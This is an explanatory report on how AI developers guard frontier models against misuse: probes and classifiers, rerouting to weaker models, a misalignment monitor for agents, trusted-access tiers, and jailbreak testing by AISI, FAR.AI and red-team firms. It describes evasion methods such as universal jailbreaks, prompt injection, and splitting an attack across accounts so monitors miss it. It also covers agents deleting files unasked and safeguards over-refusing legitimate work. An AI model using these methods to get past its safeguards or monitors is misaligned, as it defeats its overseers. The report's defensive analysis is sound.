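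Training a probe to work partway through an answer takes some care because the labels apply to whole exchanges. Two exchanges can begin with the same harmless paragraph about viruses, but only one may go on to discuss weapons. Ordinary training would push the probe to rate that paragraph as 50% likely to be harmful. The researchers instead gave each position in the text a weight proportional to exp(*z*), where *z* is the probe's score there. Positions with low scores then hardly count, so the probe can rate the opening paragraph as harmless without penalty. The researchers also averaged the scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word would not trigger a block.

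In the final system, a probe checks every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to a separate classifier. The system then combines the two scores, giving the probe's score 55% of the weight. Anthropic tested it on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025, and the table compares it with the older systems.

| | 2025 prototype | Later 2025 system | 2026 system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Input and output classifiers | Smaller input and output classifiers | Probe, then exchange classifier |
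| Testing by human attackers | Over 3,000 hours | Automated tests only | About 1,736 hours |
| Refusals on real traffic | About 44% | 0.38 points more than without classifiers | 0.05% |
| Extra computing cost | Higher than the later system | 23.7% | About 1% |

People attacked the 2026 system at length without finding a universal jailbreak, and it rarely refuses. Anthropic had no system with both properties a year earlier. The 1% figure, from Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, is an estimate for a larger model, Claude Opus 4.

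Anthropic also describes the refusal rate as an 87% improvement, which is true relative to the 0.38% from 2025. But Cunningham and colleagues measured a more recent system with separate input and output classifiers, and it refused only 0.073% of real traffic. The new system refuses about a third less than that one and uses far less compute, only 3.5% of what that one needed.

OpenAI also uses activations, for what it calls higher-risk uses. If the pattern suggests that Astra may be about to write something harmful, the system pauses sending text to the user while a separate check runs, then blocks the answer or lets it continue. The student might see a short delay, and the attacker would see the answer stop. Activation patterns differ between models, so OpenAI has to retrain and retune these classifiers for each one.

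### Sending requests to a weaker model

When a classifier flags a request, the developer can send it to a less capable model instead of refusing it. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with safeguards that do this for certain requests. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the fallback model at launch, Claude Opus 4.8, lacked the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. A student whose harmless question is flagged still gets an answer, though perhaps a less expert one. Rerouting gives an attacker no more help than asking the weaker model directly, and that model has its own safeguards.

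Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains how this works for users. The classifiers screen for offensive hacking, dual-use biology, attempts to copy Fable's abilities into another model, and some kinds of advanced AI development. They check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a user can trigger a switch with text someone else wrote. In Anthropic's own apps, users see a notice about the switch and a label showing which model answered. Software companies that use Fable through its programming interface have to set up the switching themselves, and until they do, a flagged request stops.

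Anthropic tuned these classifiers cautiously. At launch they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but much more often for biologists. Anthropic says in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it chose to launch Fable with almost all biology queries blocked because making the classifier more precise first would have delayed the general release by weeks or months. It then rewrote the classifier's constitution with detailed exceptions for harmless uses and retrained the classifier. In August, it reported that the new version sent about 85% fewer biology requests to the weaker model.

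Most people asking Fable about their lab results or symptoms should now get an answer from Fable itself. The student's question is about virology, so it would still go to the weaker model, which for biology is now Claude Opus 5. Anthropic says the new classifier still "generally" catches harmful and dual-use requests, but doesn't say how many it misses.

Even with a better classifier, Anthropic blocks some requests that it believes are harmless. It calls this band the safety margin, and made it wider for Fable than for earlier models. In cybersecurity, Anthropic sorts requests into four classes:

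| Class | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware, sabotaging power systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, developing exploits | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many, but block a large share as a safety margin |
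| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow, apart from mistakes |

A wider safety margin makes the safeguards less likely to miss a dangerous request, but it also means more refusals for people doing routine work. Anthropic can also vary the safeguards by model. For example, it lets Opus 5 answer biology questions without handing them to a weaker model, because it judges that Opus 5 can't match Fable on the long research tasks that create the most risk.

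This arrangement depends on the weaker model being too weak to give dangerous help. Anthropic has to keep checking that this is true, because it replaced Opus 4.8 with the more capable Opus 5 as the stand-in for biology within about two months.

### Monitoring what the model does unasked

The safeguards so far target users who want dangerous help, but a model working as an agent can also do damage that nobody asked for. OpenAI therefore added a misalignment monitor to Astra's public release, similar to one it uses internally. The monitor checks the agent's written reasoning and actions for signs that the agent is exceeding the user's instructions, for example by deleting files or moving sensitive data without permission. If it detects a serious problem, it can pause or end the conversation, and in some products the user can review what happened and resume. The monitor runs alongside the agent,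 so the agent may do harm before the monitor stops it. For some API requests, it can send an alert but can't pause the work. OpenAI says it applies the monitor to all of Astra's tool use outside the company, at "significant compute cost".

### Why developers train layers separately

Several layers protect better than one only if they fail on different requests. Suppose that two layers each miss 10% of harmful requests. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% of harmful requests get past both, but if they miss the same requests, 10% get past and the second layer adds nothing. OpenAI trains Astra's biology refusals separately from its classifiers to "decorrelate" the safeguards.

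There is some evidence that different kinds of safeguard fail in different ways. Cunningham and colleagues compared a probe, which reads the model's activations, with separate classifiers, which read the text, on about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers. The probe's scores agreed less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other. Combining the probe with a separate classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two separate classifiers, even though the probe needed far less compute. All of them had learned from the same training data, so the difference probably came from the probe's use of activations instead of text.

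Sharma and colleagues measured what each layer added on a sample of prompts from their own red-teaming. About 16% of the attacks succeeded against a model with no safety training, and about 14% against one with it. An input classifier cut this to 2%, and an output classifier to 0.5%. The classifiers therefore accounted for nearly all of the reduction on these attacks. The sample probably understates what safety training contributes against ordinary misuse, because the participants wrote these prompts to get past safeguards.

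Multiplying the layers' miss rates overstates the protection, because real attackers keep adjusting a request until it gets past every layer, rather than sending requests at random. Adding layers can also block more harmless requests. If either of two layers can block a request by itself, and each wrongly blocks a different 1% of harmless requests, together they block 2%. A topic filter and monitor avoid this problem, because the system blocks a request only if the filter flags it and the monitor then confirms the flag.

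### What legitimate users lose

A low refusal rate still affects many people when a service is large. At 0.05%, a classifier would block 500 exchanges in every million. If, for illustration, ten of those were real attempts to cause harm, the other 490 would be harmless exchanges in which a user lost an answer. Blocking them may well be worth it to prevent a biological weapon, but it is harder to justify for routine security work.

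The refusals also mainly affect people whose work resembles an attack. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers increased refusals more for chemistry questions than for general traffic, and Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than their separate classifiers did. Security defenders often build a working demonstration of a flaw to decide how urgently to fix it, but Astra, with its standard safeguards, completed only 2.4% of the tasks of this kind that OpenAI gave it. Anthropic advises against using Fable 5 for professional biology research or drug development.

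Outside testers have run into the same limits. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their test questions or passed them to the weaker model. Some organisations also withheld private test questions because Anthropic now keeps users' prompts and Fable's answers for 30 days. Safeguards and the rules that support them can make it harder for outsiders to find out what a model can do.

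When safeguards block or interrupt legitimate work by mistake, users also lose time and money. Before launch, OpenAI warned that Astra's checks might interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious link to cybersecurity. As of September 2026, Anthropic charged for some requests, including in biology, that it blocked before Fable had written anything. The charge was meant to make coordinated attacks on its safeguards more expensive, but a biologist whose request was blocked by mistake could also have to pay it.

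The August update to Fable's biology classifier suggests that developers can remove many of these mistakes with a few more weeks of work. Such work probably can't help in cases like the student's, because a real student and an attacker posing as one can send the same words. To tell them apart, a developer needs to know who is asking and what they are authorised to do.

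## Deciding who may use the full capability

Cybersecurity has the same problem. A security team that hears of a new flaw in its web software often wants an exploit, code that takes advantage of the flaw, to test whether its servers are at risk and whether the repair works. An intruder wants the same code to break into those servers. A better classifier can't separate the two requests, because the difference is who owns the servers. Trusted access deals with this by loosening the safeguards only for users the developer has checked.

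OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates this with a known flaw in React, a widely used toolkit for building websites. When a user asked for an exploit, GPT-5.5 with its standard safeguards refused and offered to write a scanner for vulnerable versions instead. With the looser safeguards that OpenAI gives verified defenders, the same model wrote the exploit and a practice server to try it on, but declined to run the exploit against a live website. A third version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, built a tool for attacking the live site and tested it on a local copy. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* now suggests that new customers ask for the React exploit to check that their access works.

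### Choosing what to reserve

OpenAI started its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. Individuals who passed an automated identity check met fewer refusals on existing models, while a few organisations received more permissive models. According to OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), the company began expanding the programme in April to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also added higher tiers, whose members could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a variant trained to refuse less and to analyse compiled software without its source code.

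GPT-5.5-Cyber followed in May for defenders of critical infrastructure. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how OpenAI split the programme, by then called Daybreak, into two tiers in August. Daybreak Blue loosens the safeguards on general-purpose models for everyday defensive work. Daybreak Red adds specialised models, beginning with GPT-5.6-Cyber, for teams that develop exploits or attack systems with the owner's permission.

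The two tiers loosen safeguards in different ways. Daybreak Blue removes the classifiers around GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model is still trained to refuse some requests, such as those to attack live systems. To get past those refusals, OpenAI had to train a separate, specialised model for the other tier. Removing classifiers is easier to reverse, since the company can switch them back on for a single request. The specialised model is itself trained to refuse less, so its safety depends much more on who has access to it.

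OpenAI reserved a large part of Astra's security work for users in its trusted programme. The blog post *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026) points out that the public version reviews code and patches flaws but won't write even a proof of concept (a basic working exploit). For anyone outside the programme, OpenAI's monitors also limit large-scale searches for flaws by AI agents and the building of attacks that combine several exploits.

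### Checking people and organisations

Individual applicants for Daybreak Blue must be at least 18 and have a paid account. The programmer Willison (2026) noted that applicants prove their identity with a photo of a government document, which the company Persona processes. OpenAI also requires a physical security key, a small device that they need to sign in. The secret on the key must be impossible to copy, so a passkey stored on a phone or in a password manager doesn't count. OpenAI doesn't offer the programme in every region.

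Organisations go through a business check, also run by Persona, and then OpenAI's own review of whether they are eligible and suitable. OpenAI may ask what security work they do and which tasks they want help with. After approval, an administrator still has to switch the access on for particular employees or projects. In Codex, OpenAI's coding app, an employee also has to turn it on before sending a request. This keeps the looser safeguards away from staff who don't need them.

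These checks can establish who someone is and whether they control their account, but not whether they have permission to attack a particular server. For that, OpenAI relies on users' promises to work only on systems they own or have explicit authority to test. An identity check still discourages abuse because it gives investigators a name, but a determined attacker with a clean record could pass it.

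### What approval unlocks

The access a user gets depends on both the tier and the model. OpenAI has kept its newer and stronger models under tighter limits, as this selection from its current rules shows:

| Model | No approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
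| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, with separate approval |

When OpenAI released Astra in September, it published tests of the model with and without Daybreak Blue. Astra completed 2.4% of proof-of-concept exploits without it and 92% with it, which shows that safeguards, not a lack of skill, hold the public version back. OpenAI's first restriction is on exploits. The public can get help finding and repairing a flaw, but only approved defenders can get working proof that someone could exploit it.

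In cyber red-teaming, where testers attack a system with its owner's permission, Astra's rate rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. Blue therefore allows most, but not all, of this work. The remaining 23% could include failures of skill as well as refusals, so it is only a rough measure of how much OpenAI meant to withhold.

Even with Blue, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of the requests in another test. OpenAI's system card calls these "arbitrary cyber requests", but the August announcement explains that they cover advanced work, such as chaining exploits together, getting around login checks and gaining higher privileges on a machine. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with standard safeguards and 2.0% with Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, which is available only through Red, completed 95.0%. The 3.5% therefore reflects the limits of Blue access, since OpenAI does provide this kind of help through Red.

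Most Blue users cannot get the version of Astra that OpenAI tested, because Astra currently keeps its standard safeguards for them unless their organisation also has Red approval. OpenAI says it is working to change this. In the meantime, it suggests they use GPT-6 Sol, which it rates High in cybersecurity, one level below Astra. For someone with Blue alone, the public version's 2.4% is probably a better guide to Astra than the 92%.

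### Limits that remain after approval

OpenAI wrote in May that its safeguards would still block verified users from stealing credentials, hiding inside a network, deploying malware or exploiting other people's systems. That list looks less fixed since August, when the company showed GPT-5.6-Cyber agreeing to write a tool that gets around a Mac's password prompts and decrypts the browser's cookies. Both an authorised tester and someone stealing logins might need such a tool. At the highest tier, what the safeguards allow seems to depend less on what the code does than on whether the user has permission to run it.

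OpenAI keeps monitoring trusted users. Approved customers may use the looser settings only for internal security work, and may not resell the access or build it into a product for their customers. Requests that look abusive or too ambiguous can fail even with Red.

A user can also lose access without doing anything harmful. An individual's approval can lapse if they switch off the required account security or no longer have a qualifying key. They then have to repeat the identity check and may not be approved again. As with any account, theirs can also be restricted or banned for misuse.

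OpenAI has made mistakes in this process too. It found a technical fault in its verification system, removed access from the affected Blue accounts and apologised. In the forum thread *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, one user described passing verification, using Daybreak for a day and then losing access without explanation. It is unclear whether the same fault caused this.

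### Biology and institutional trust

OpenAI's biology programme grants access through institutions. An early version, the *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, was for selected institutions that had service agreements with OpenAI, and the company considered their biosafety and security controls before admitting them. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* now invites vetted organisations to apply for less restricted use of OpenAI's general models. Applicants must describe their organisation and planned work.

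OpenAI has a separate application route for GPT-Rosalind, its model for life sciences research. *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes how the company pays for trusted developers to use the model to build tools for tasks such as detecting outbreaks early.

The graduate student whose virus won't grow could therefore get a detailed answer if their university had approval, but couldn't apply alone as a security researcher can. There is a reasonable case for this difference, since OpenAI can ask a laboratory about its biosafety rules, supervisors and controlled stocks of dangerous material, but can't learn from an identity document what someone will do with a virus. Requiring institutional approval also excludes independent scientists and those at institutions that haven't applied.

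### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic's classifier exemptions, much like Daybreak Blue for GPT-5.6 Sol, leave the model's own training in place. By the time OpenAI released Astra, Anthropic and Google kept the most capable cyber configurations of Opus 5, Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash behind separate access tiers, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*. A defender who wants to use models from several companies may therefore have to pass each company's check, because approval by one doesn't commit the others.

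### How restricted access fails

Identity checks are of little use if someone else can take over the account afterwards. Security keys make this harder, because an attacker who tricks a user into revealing a password still can't sign in without the key. They don't help if the attacker controls the user's computer while the user is signed in.

Businesses that connect their own software to a model use an API key, a string of characters that works like a password. A thief may be able to use a stolen key from anywhere. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI by default accepts API requests only from network addresses the customer has listed, so a stolen key alone isn't enough to gain access.

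Insiders are harder to stop because they already have authorized access. In April, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, to about 40 companies to help them secure their software. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes a Bloomberg report that a private Discord group had reached the model on the day Anthropic announced it. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group reportedly used that person's access and leaked information about Anthropic's past practices to guess where the model was. The group hadn't used the model for attacks but still had access at the time of the report, and Anthropic said it was investigating.

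David Lindner, security chief at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people at those companies probably had access. As an illustration with invented numbers, if each person independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking access in a year, the chance of at least one leak among *n* people is 1 − 0.9999^*n*. This is about 1% for 100 people, 39% for 5,000 and over 99% for 50,000. A developer can close a leaked account once it notices the leak, so this kind of leak is less serious than a theft of the weights.

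Attackers might split an operation between accounts, using ordinary ones for the harmless-looking steps and a trusted one only for the step that the public version refuses, so that no single account looks alarming. OpenAI tries to judge risk across a whole operation, and its monitors can review a longer period of activity for accounts it considers high risk. But OpenAI has to suspect an account first, and a careful attacker would try to avoid suspicion.

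The problem grows when a business sends many people's requests through one account. OpenAI lets such businesses label each request with an identifier for the person who made it, but the labels help investigators only if the business uses them properly.

Some customers have an agreement, called zero data retention, that OpenAI won't keep their prompts and answers. Automated systems can still check requests as they arrive, but investigators have much less to examine if they later suspect an attack. OpenAI warned in April that it might limit access to its permissive models for these customers, and for customers who use its models through another company's platform, where it may not know who is asking or why. Daybreak approval doesn't include zero data retention, and projects with zero data retention generally need an extra arrangement, called Private Safety Processing, to use GPT-6 Cyber.

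### Who should decide

OpenAI's programme conflicts somewhat with the company's own principles. In April it wrote that it isn't "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It promised clear, objective criteria, such as identity checks, and said it would automate them over time. Its current rules are more discretionary, because OpenAI also considers "the applicant's ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which probably favours well-known firms over a lone researcher. Individuals can't apply for Red, although a few have access as exceptions.

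These limits affect people doing ordinary work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders faced high refusal rates across frontier models. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a biomedical researcher accepted the need for safeguards but objected to reserving useful scientific tools for people at selected institutions. The objection is persuasive because small organisations are often the least able to defend themselves. Lindner expects attacks that use AI to hit smaller companies disproportionately.

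OpenAI has responded mainly by widening access and lowering its price. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) commits $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support, most of it intended for use within six months. The company is prioritising groups such as water utilities, local governments, community banks and the volunteers who maintain open-source software. OpenAI had approved about 2,000 organisations and workspaces at the time. It has also agreed to approve every verified government body in the United States for Daybreak Blue at half price.

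Subsidies address the cost of access better than the limits on what people may use. A water utility with subsidised Blue access gets fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol but still faces Astra's standard safeguards. Partners can fill part of the gap, since more than 35 products and services now include Daybreak models. Their customers can benefit without applying to OpenAI, but they depend on a chosen partner and the uses it offers.

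Another reply is that people without access benefit from the work of those who have it. OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find a serious flaw in Chrome, and Google's fix protects everyone who installs the update. This is a good argument for giving the strongest tools first to the makers of widely used software. Giving them early access is less helpful to a hospital or town whose weak point is an old system that nobody else runs.

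It is still unclear how an applicant can contest a refusal. OpenAI's support staff can't override a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. Tech Jacks Solutions, discussing GPT-Rosalind, pointed out that there is no public framework for challenging a denial or auditing how a company grants access. A private company has to make some of these decisions if it is to release the model at all, but others could also judge whether it made them fairly.

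Approving more applicants would make the system fairer, but it would also increase the risk of leaks that Lindner described. Offering an independent appeal and publishing how many applicants a company rejects, and why, would weaken security much less, because neither would require the company to approve anyone who failed a sound check.

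## Testing whether the safeguards hold

Most users, including any attackers among them, never apply for trusted access, so they face the standard safeguards. Because attackers keep adjusting their requests, a good score on ordinary traffic doesn't guarantee that these safeguards will stop them. Before release, a developer therefore needs to know how well the whole system withstands people trying to get past it.

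### What the tests have to show

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models and their safeguards, recommends a procedure in *Principles for safeguard evaluation*. The developer first states what its safeguards must prevent and which attackers it has in mind. It then lists the safeguards, gathers evidence that they work, plans when to test them again, and decides whether the evidence and the plan are good enough. AISI wants outsiders to gather some of the evidence or at least check it. Stating the requirement first matters because a developer that writes it after testing can choose one it has already met.

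For Astra, OpenAI required safeguards that "robustly prevent" attackers from using the model to exploit unknown flaws in hardened critical systems or to carry out complete attacks on hardened targets. Both take sustained help. OpenAI expects useful help in cybersecurity to take dozens or hundreds of exchanges, and argues that if each one needed its own jailbreak, the effort required of an attacker would grow exponentially. It makes a similar argument in biology, where it worries more about repeated, tailored troubleshooting than about one answer getting past one layer of safeguards.

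How much safeguards hinder an attacker depends on what happens after a refusal. Suppose an operation has 20 steps and each attempt at a step gets past the safeguards half the time. If a single refusal ends the operation, perhaps because the developer closes the account, about one operation in a million succeeds. If the attacker can retry each step until it works, the whole operation takes 40 attempts on average. The developer therefore has to detect and stop users who keep retrying, as well as refuse individual requests.

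An attacker can get around this problem by finding one universal jailbreak and using it at every step, so testers look for universal jailbreaks above all. OpenAI thinks some probably exist for any model built with deep learning, so it aims to make finding one take "considerable time and effort". The tests mostly measure how much time and effort an attacker would need.

### Fixed sets of known attacks

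The simplest test replays attacks that the testers already have. OpenAI built a set of these attacks by instructing attacker models to write prompts that would get past GPT models. It then ran the prompts against each model alone, without the classifiers and monitors that surround it in real use. The table shows how often two of the models refused, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Type of attack | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
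|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% (3.6–8.1) | 97.3% (95.6–98.7) |
| Biology, severe | 10.3% (7.4–13.5) | 98.2% (96.8–99.5) |
| Cyber | 59.0% (53.9–64.1) | 91.5% (88.4–94.4) |

The comparison puts GPT-5.6 Sol at a disadvantage because OpenAI designed the prompts to defeat earlier models. Astra's own scores are still impressive, but 8.5% of the cyber attacks got through. The intervals account only for the limited number of prompts, not for attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

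Developers test the outer layers in a similar way. The monitoring system around OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models caught 94.8% of the high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of the cyber ones in a deliberately difficult set of examples.

Outsiders can test the complete system with a fixed set of attacks. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) did this in *AI Security Leaderboard* for FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit. They collected 67 jailbreak components, mostly from public sources, and combined them into 1,500 attacks, of which 1,000 were assembled at random and 500 were designed by an experienced red-teamer. They drew on 360 harmful requests about weapons and cyberattacks, and called an attack universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one field. To save money, they tried each attack on a few requests first and continued only if it did well.

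| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The $14,000 figure, from FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), is a statistical lower bound. All the costs are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, so they are more useful for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would spend.

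Fixed attacks are very good at exposing weak safeguards. If a model's safeguards fail for $58, a more sophisticated test is unnecessary. Fixed attacks are less informative about strong safeguards because they don't adjust to the model's responses. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that do, which cost more to run, but they think such attacks can be especially effective against the best-defended models.

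### Attackers that adapt

OpenAI also tested Astra against automated attackers that hold a conversation with it and change their approach based on its answers. If an attacker gets *n* attempts, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them.

A model's chance of withstanding every attack falls quickly as the number of attempts grows. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, a model would withstand 10 attempts about 90% of the time, but 100 attempts only 37% of the time and 500 attempts less than 1% of the time. Astra did better than earlier models in this test, even though OpenAI had not used these attackers in training. As with the fixed set, OpenAI tested the model without its outer layers.

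The security company Gray Swan ran a related test of Astra that also allowed for repeated attempts. It covered prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as a web page, to turn the agent against its user. Over 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated success rate was 8.5% against Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

Developers can also use programs to search for new jailbreaks at scale. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU-hours to attack GPT-5.6 and its safeguards, equivalent to running one A100 chip for about 80 years. The best universal jailbreak it found initially succeeded on 10.0% of tasks in CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. After OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, the rate fell to 0%, though this result applies only to that one attack.

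One part of OpenAI's automated testing of Astra used about 200,000 GPU-hours, not counting the computing that the attacking models used. Those models could read Astra's private reasoning and OpenAI's internal safeguard policies. Real attackers can't see either, and both make it easier to work out why an attack failed.

Cyber jailbreaks from earlier testing and systematic variations on known attacks produced no successful exploits on ExploitBench. A search for new methods, however, found jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits. OpenAI introduced mitigations for these jailbreaks and is still testing whether they work against new and adapted attacks.

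The new jailbreaks may be the most useful result in Astra's published safeguard tests, because they show that a determined search could still find ways past the safeguards after all the earlier strengthening. It would help to know how much computing it took to find each one, since that is closer to the effort an attacker would need. OpenAI instead published part of the total effort.

Automated search can also succeed where people have failed. Human attackers had spent about 1,700 hours on Anthropic's 2026 classifier system without finding a universal jailbreak. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute announced an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this attack at Anthropic on three Claude models, in which 92% to 100% of harmful biology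 requests got past the company's deployed classifier. The test used only 25 requests, but rates that high are unlikely to be due to chance.

### Outside experts with extra visibility

A company's own testers may share the assumptions of the people who built the safeguards, and their employer wants to release the model. Outside experts are less likely to have either problem. Developers often show them more than an ordinary user sees, to help them find weak points faster. For example, OpenAI told Astra's outside testers which stage of the safeguards had blocked an attempt.

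If experts fail despite this extra visibility, that is stronger evidence for the safeguards than if they had failed without it. If they succeed within hours, a real attacker of equal skill might need longer without it.

Four private red-teaming firms looked for jailbreaks in Astra and found none that met OpenAI's severity criteria. To qualify, a jailbreak had to unlock help that OpenAI's policies forbid while leaving the model able to do the work. OpenAI says its outside testers have experience from earlier launches, so they probably knew where to look. It doesn't say how long the four firms spent on Astra, though it said that four firms tested GPT-5.6 for more than a month.

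With its safeguards on, Astra refused 82.9% of SecureBio's harmful biology requests, even though SecureBio counted answers that avoided the substance of a question as refusals. On OpenAI's own severe prompts, 99.8% of its answers were safe without the outer safeguards. Extra safeguards shouldn't make a system refuse less, so the gap probably comes from differences in the requests and in how testers graded the answers. A high score on a company's own test shows that the model follows the company's policy, but outsiders may still think the policy allows too much.

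AISI tested GPT-5.6 in several rounds, with access to the monitor's written reasoning, the exact wording of OpenAI's policies and live feedback from the classifiers. It found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours. Some worked throughout long agent tasks such as finding flaws and developing exploits. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block each jailbreak AISI had reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

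OpenAI's account of Astra's safeguard testing doesn't include a test by AISI. This is a significant gap because AISI broke the previous model's cyber safeguards in every round of testing. Astra's safeguards may well take longer to break, but AISI has published no figure showing this.

AISI's earlier figures show that safeguards have improved. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reported that the time AISI needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours in six months. UKTN (2025), a technology news site, described the same trend in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* as a roughly 40-fold improvement. However, AISI had still found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested.

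The improvement is also uneven. Davies, who leads AISI's red team, reported that it took 5 hours to get help with biological misuse but 10 minutes to get other harmful content. More capable models were not much harder to jailbreak, and capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation between models. Davies attributes the improvement to engineering work on safeguards, which suggests that developers can't rely on greater capability alone to make a model harder to jailbreak.

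More recently, testers still broke safeguards within hours. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that Davies's team took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. According to The Decoder, AISI also took six hours to develop a universal cyber jailbreak for GPT-5.5. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version.

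These times come from different models and tasks, and AISI's methods have presumably improved, so safeguards could have become stronger even if the times haven't risen. Even so, a safeguard that takes specialists with inside information six hours to get past is a real obstacle for an amateur but probably a small one for a well-funded hacking group.

### Bounties

A bug bounty pays outsiders for flaws they report, and a developer can use one to test safeguards against a much wider range of people than it could hire. Anthropic used a bounty to test its 2025 prototype against the 183 active attackers. It has since opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, to collect cyber jailbreaks for Fable 5. Bounties produce usable attacks, and some of the 28 jailbreaks that Zhu and colleagues used in their tests came from submissions to Anthropic's bounty.

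A bounty that receives few reports is hard to interpret. The safeguards may be strong, or the reward may be too small to interest skilled people. Someone who finds a valuable jailbreak might also keep it or sell it instead of reporting it. Readers need to know how many people made a serious attempt, for how long, and what they stood to earn.

Researchers may also be reluctant to report what they find. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that researchers have no safe and reliable way to tell AI companies about jailbreaks. If that is right, a small number of reports partly reflects a poor reporting system. Gleave runs FAR.AI, whose staff look for such flaws, so he has direct experience of the problem and an interest in fixing it.

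### How bad is a jailbreak?

In June 2026, the US government restricted Fable 5 three days after its release because of a cyber jailbreak, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. It lifted the restrictions on 30 June. Companies and governments had no agreed way to describe how serious such a flaw was, and after the model returned, Anthropic published a draft scale. It runs from 0 to 4, with each level several times more serious than the one below, and combines scores for four factors:

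| Factor | Question |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond tools they already have? |
| Breadth | On how many different targets and tasks does it work? |
| Ease of weaponisation | How little work does it take to turn the jailbreak into a real attack? |
| Discoverability | How easily could an attacker learn of it or find it? |

A jailbreak that adds nothing to an attacker's existing abilities gets 0 overall, whatever its other scores. Otherwise, the total of its scores sets a level that graders can raise but not lower. They might raise it, for example, if the problem has no quick fix.

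Anthropic illustrates the first factor with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell just before then would have been severe, assuming no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would score 0 today, because every scanner detects the flaw.

This makes sense for deciding how urgently to respond to one jailbreak. But if a competitor releases an equally capable model with weak safeguards, a jailbreak of the better-protected model scores as less severe on this scale, even though attackers now have more options. A falling score therefore doesn't necessarily mean the public is safer.

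OpenAI grades jailbreaks by how much prohibited help they get from the model and how much of its ability the model keeps. In cybersecurity, its testers first try a jailbreak on a small part of ExploitBench, then run the full benchmark to see how much worse the jailbroken model performs. OpenAI is working with other companies on a common rating system.

How much ability a model keeps after a jailbreak matters, because a jailbreak can make it worse at its work. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) found that some jailbreaks made a model up to 91% less useful, and that larger models lost just as much. If this were still true, even a successful attacker would often get a poor assistant.

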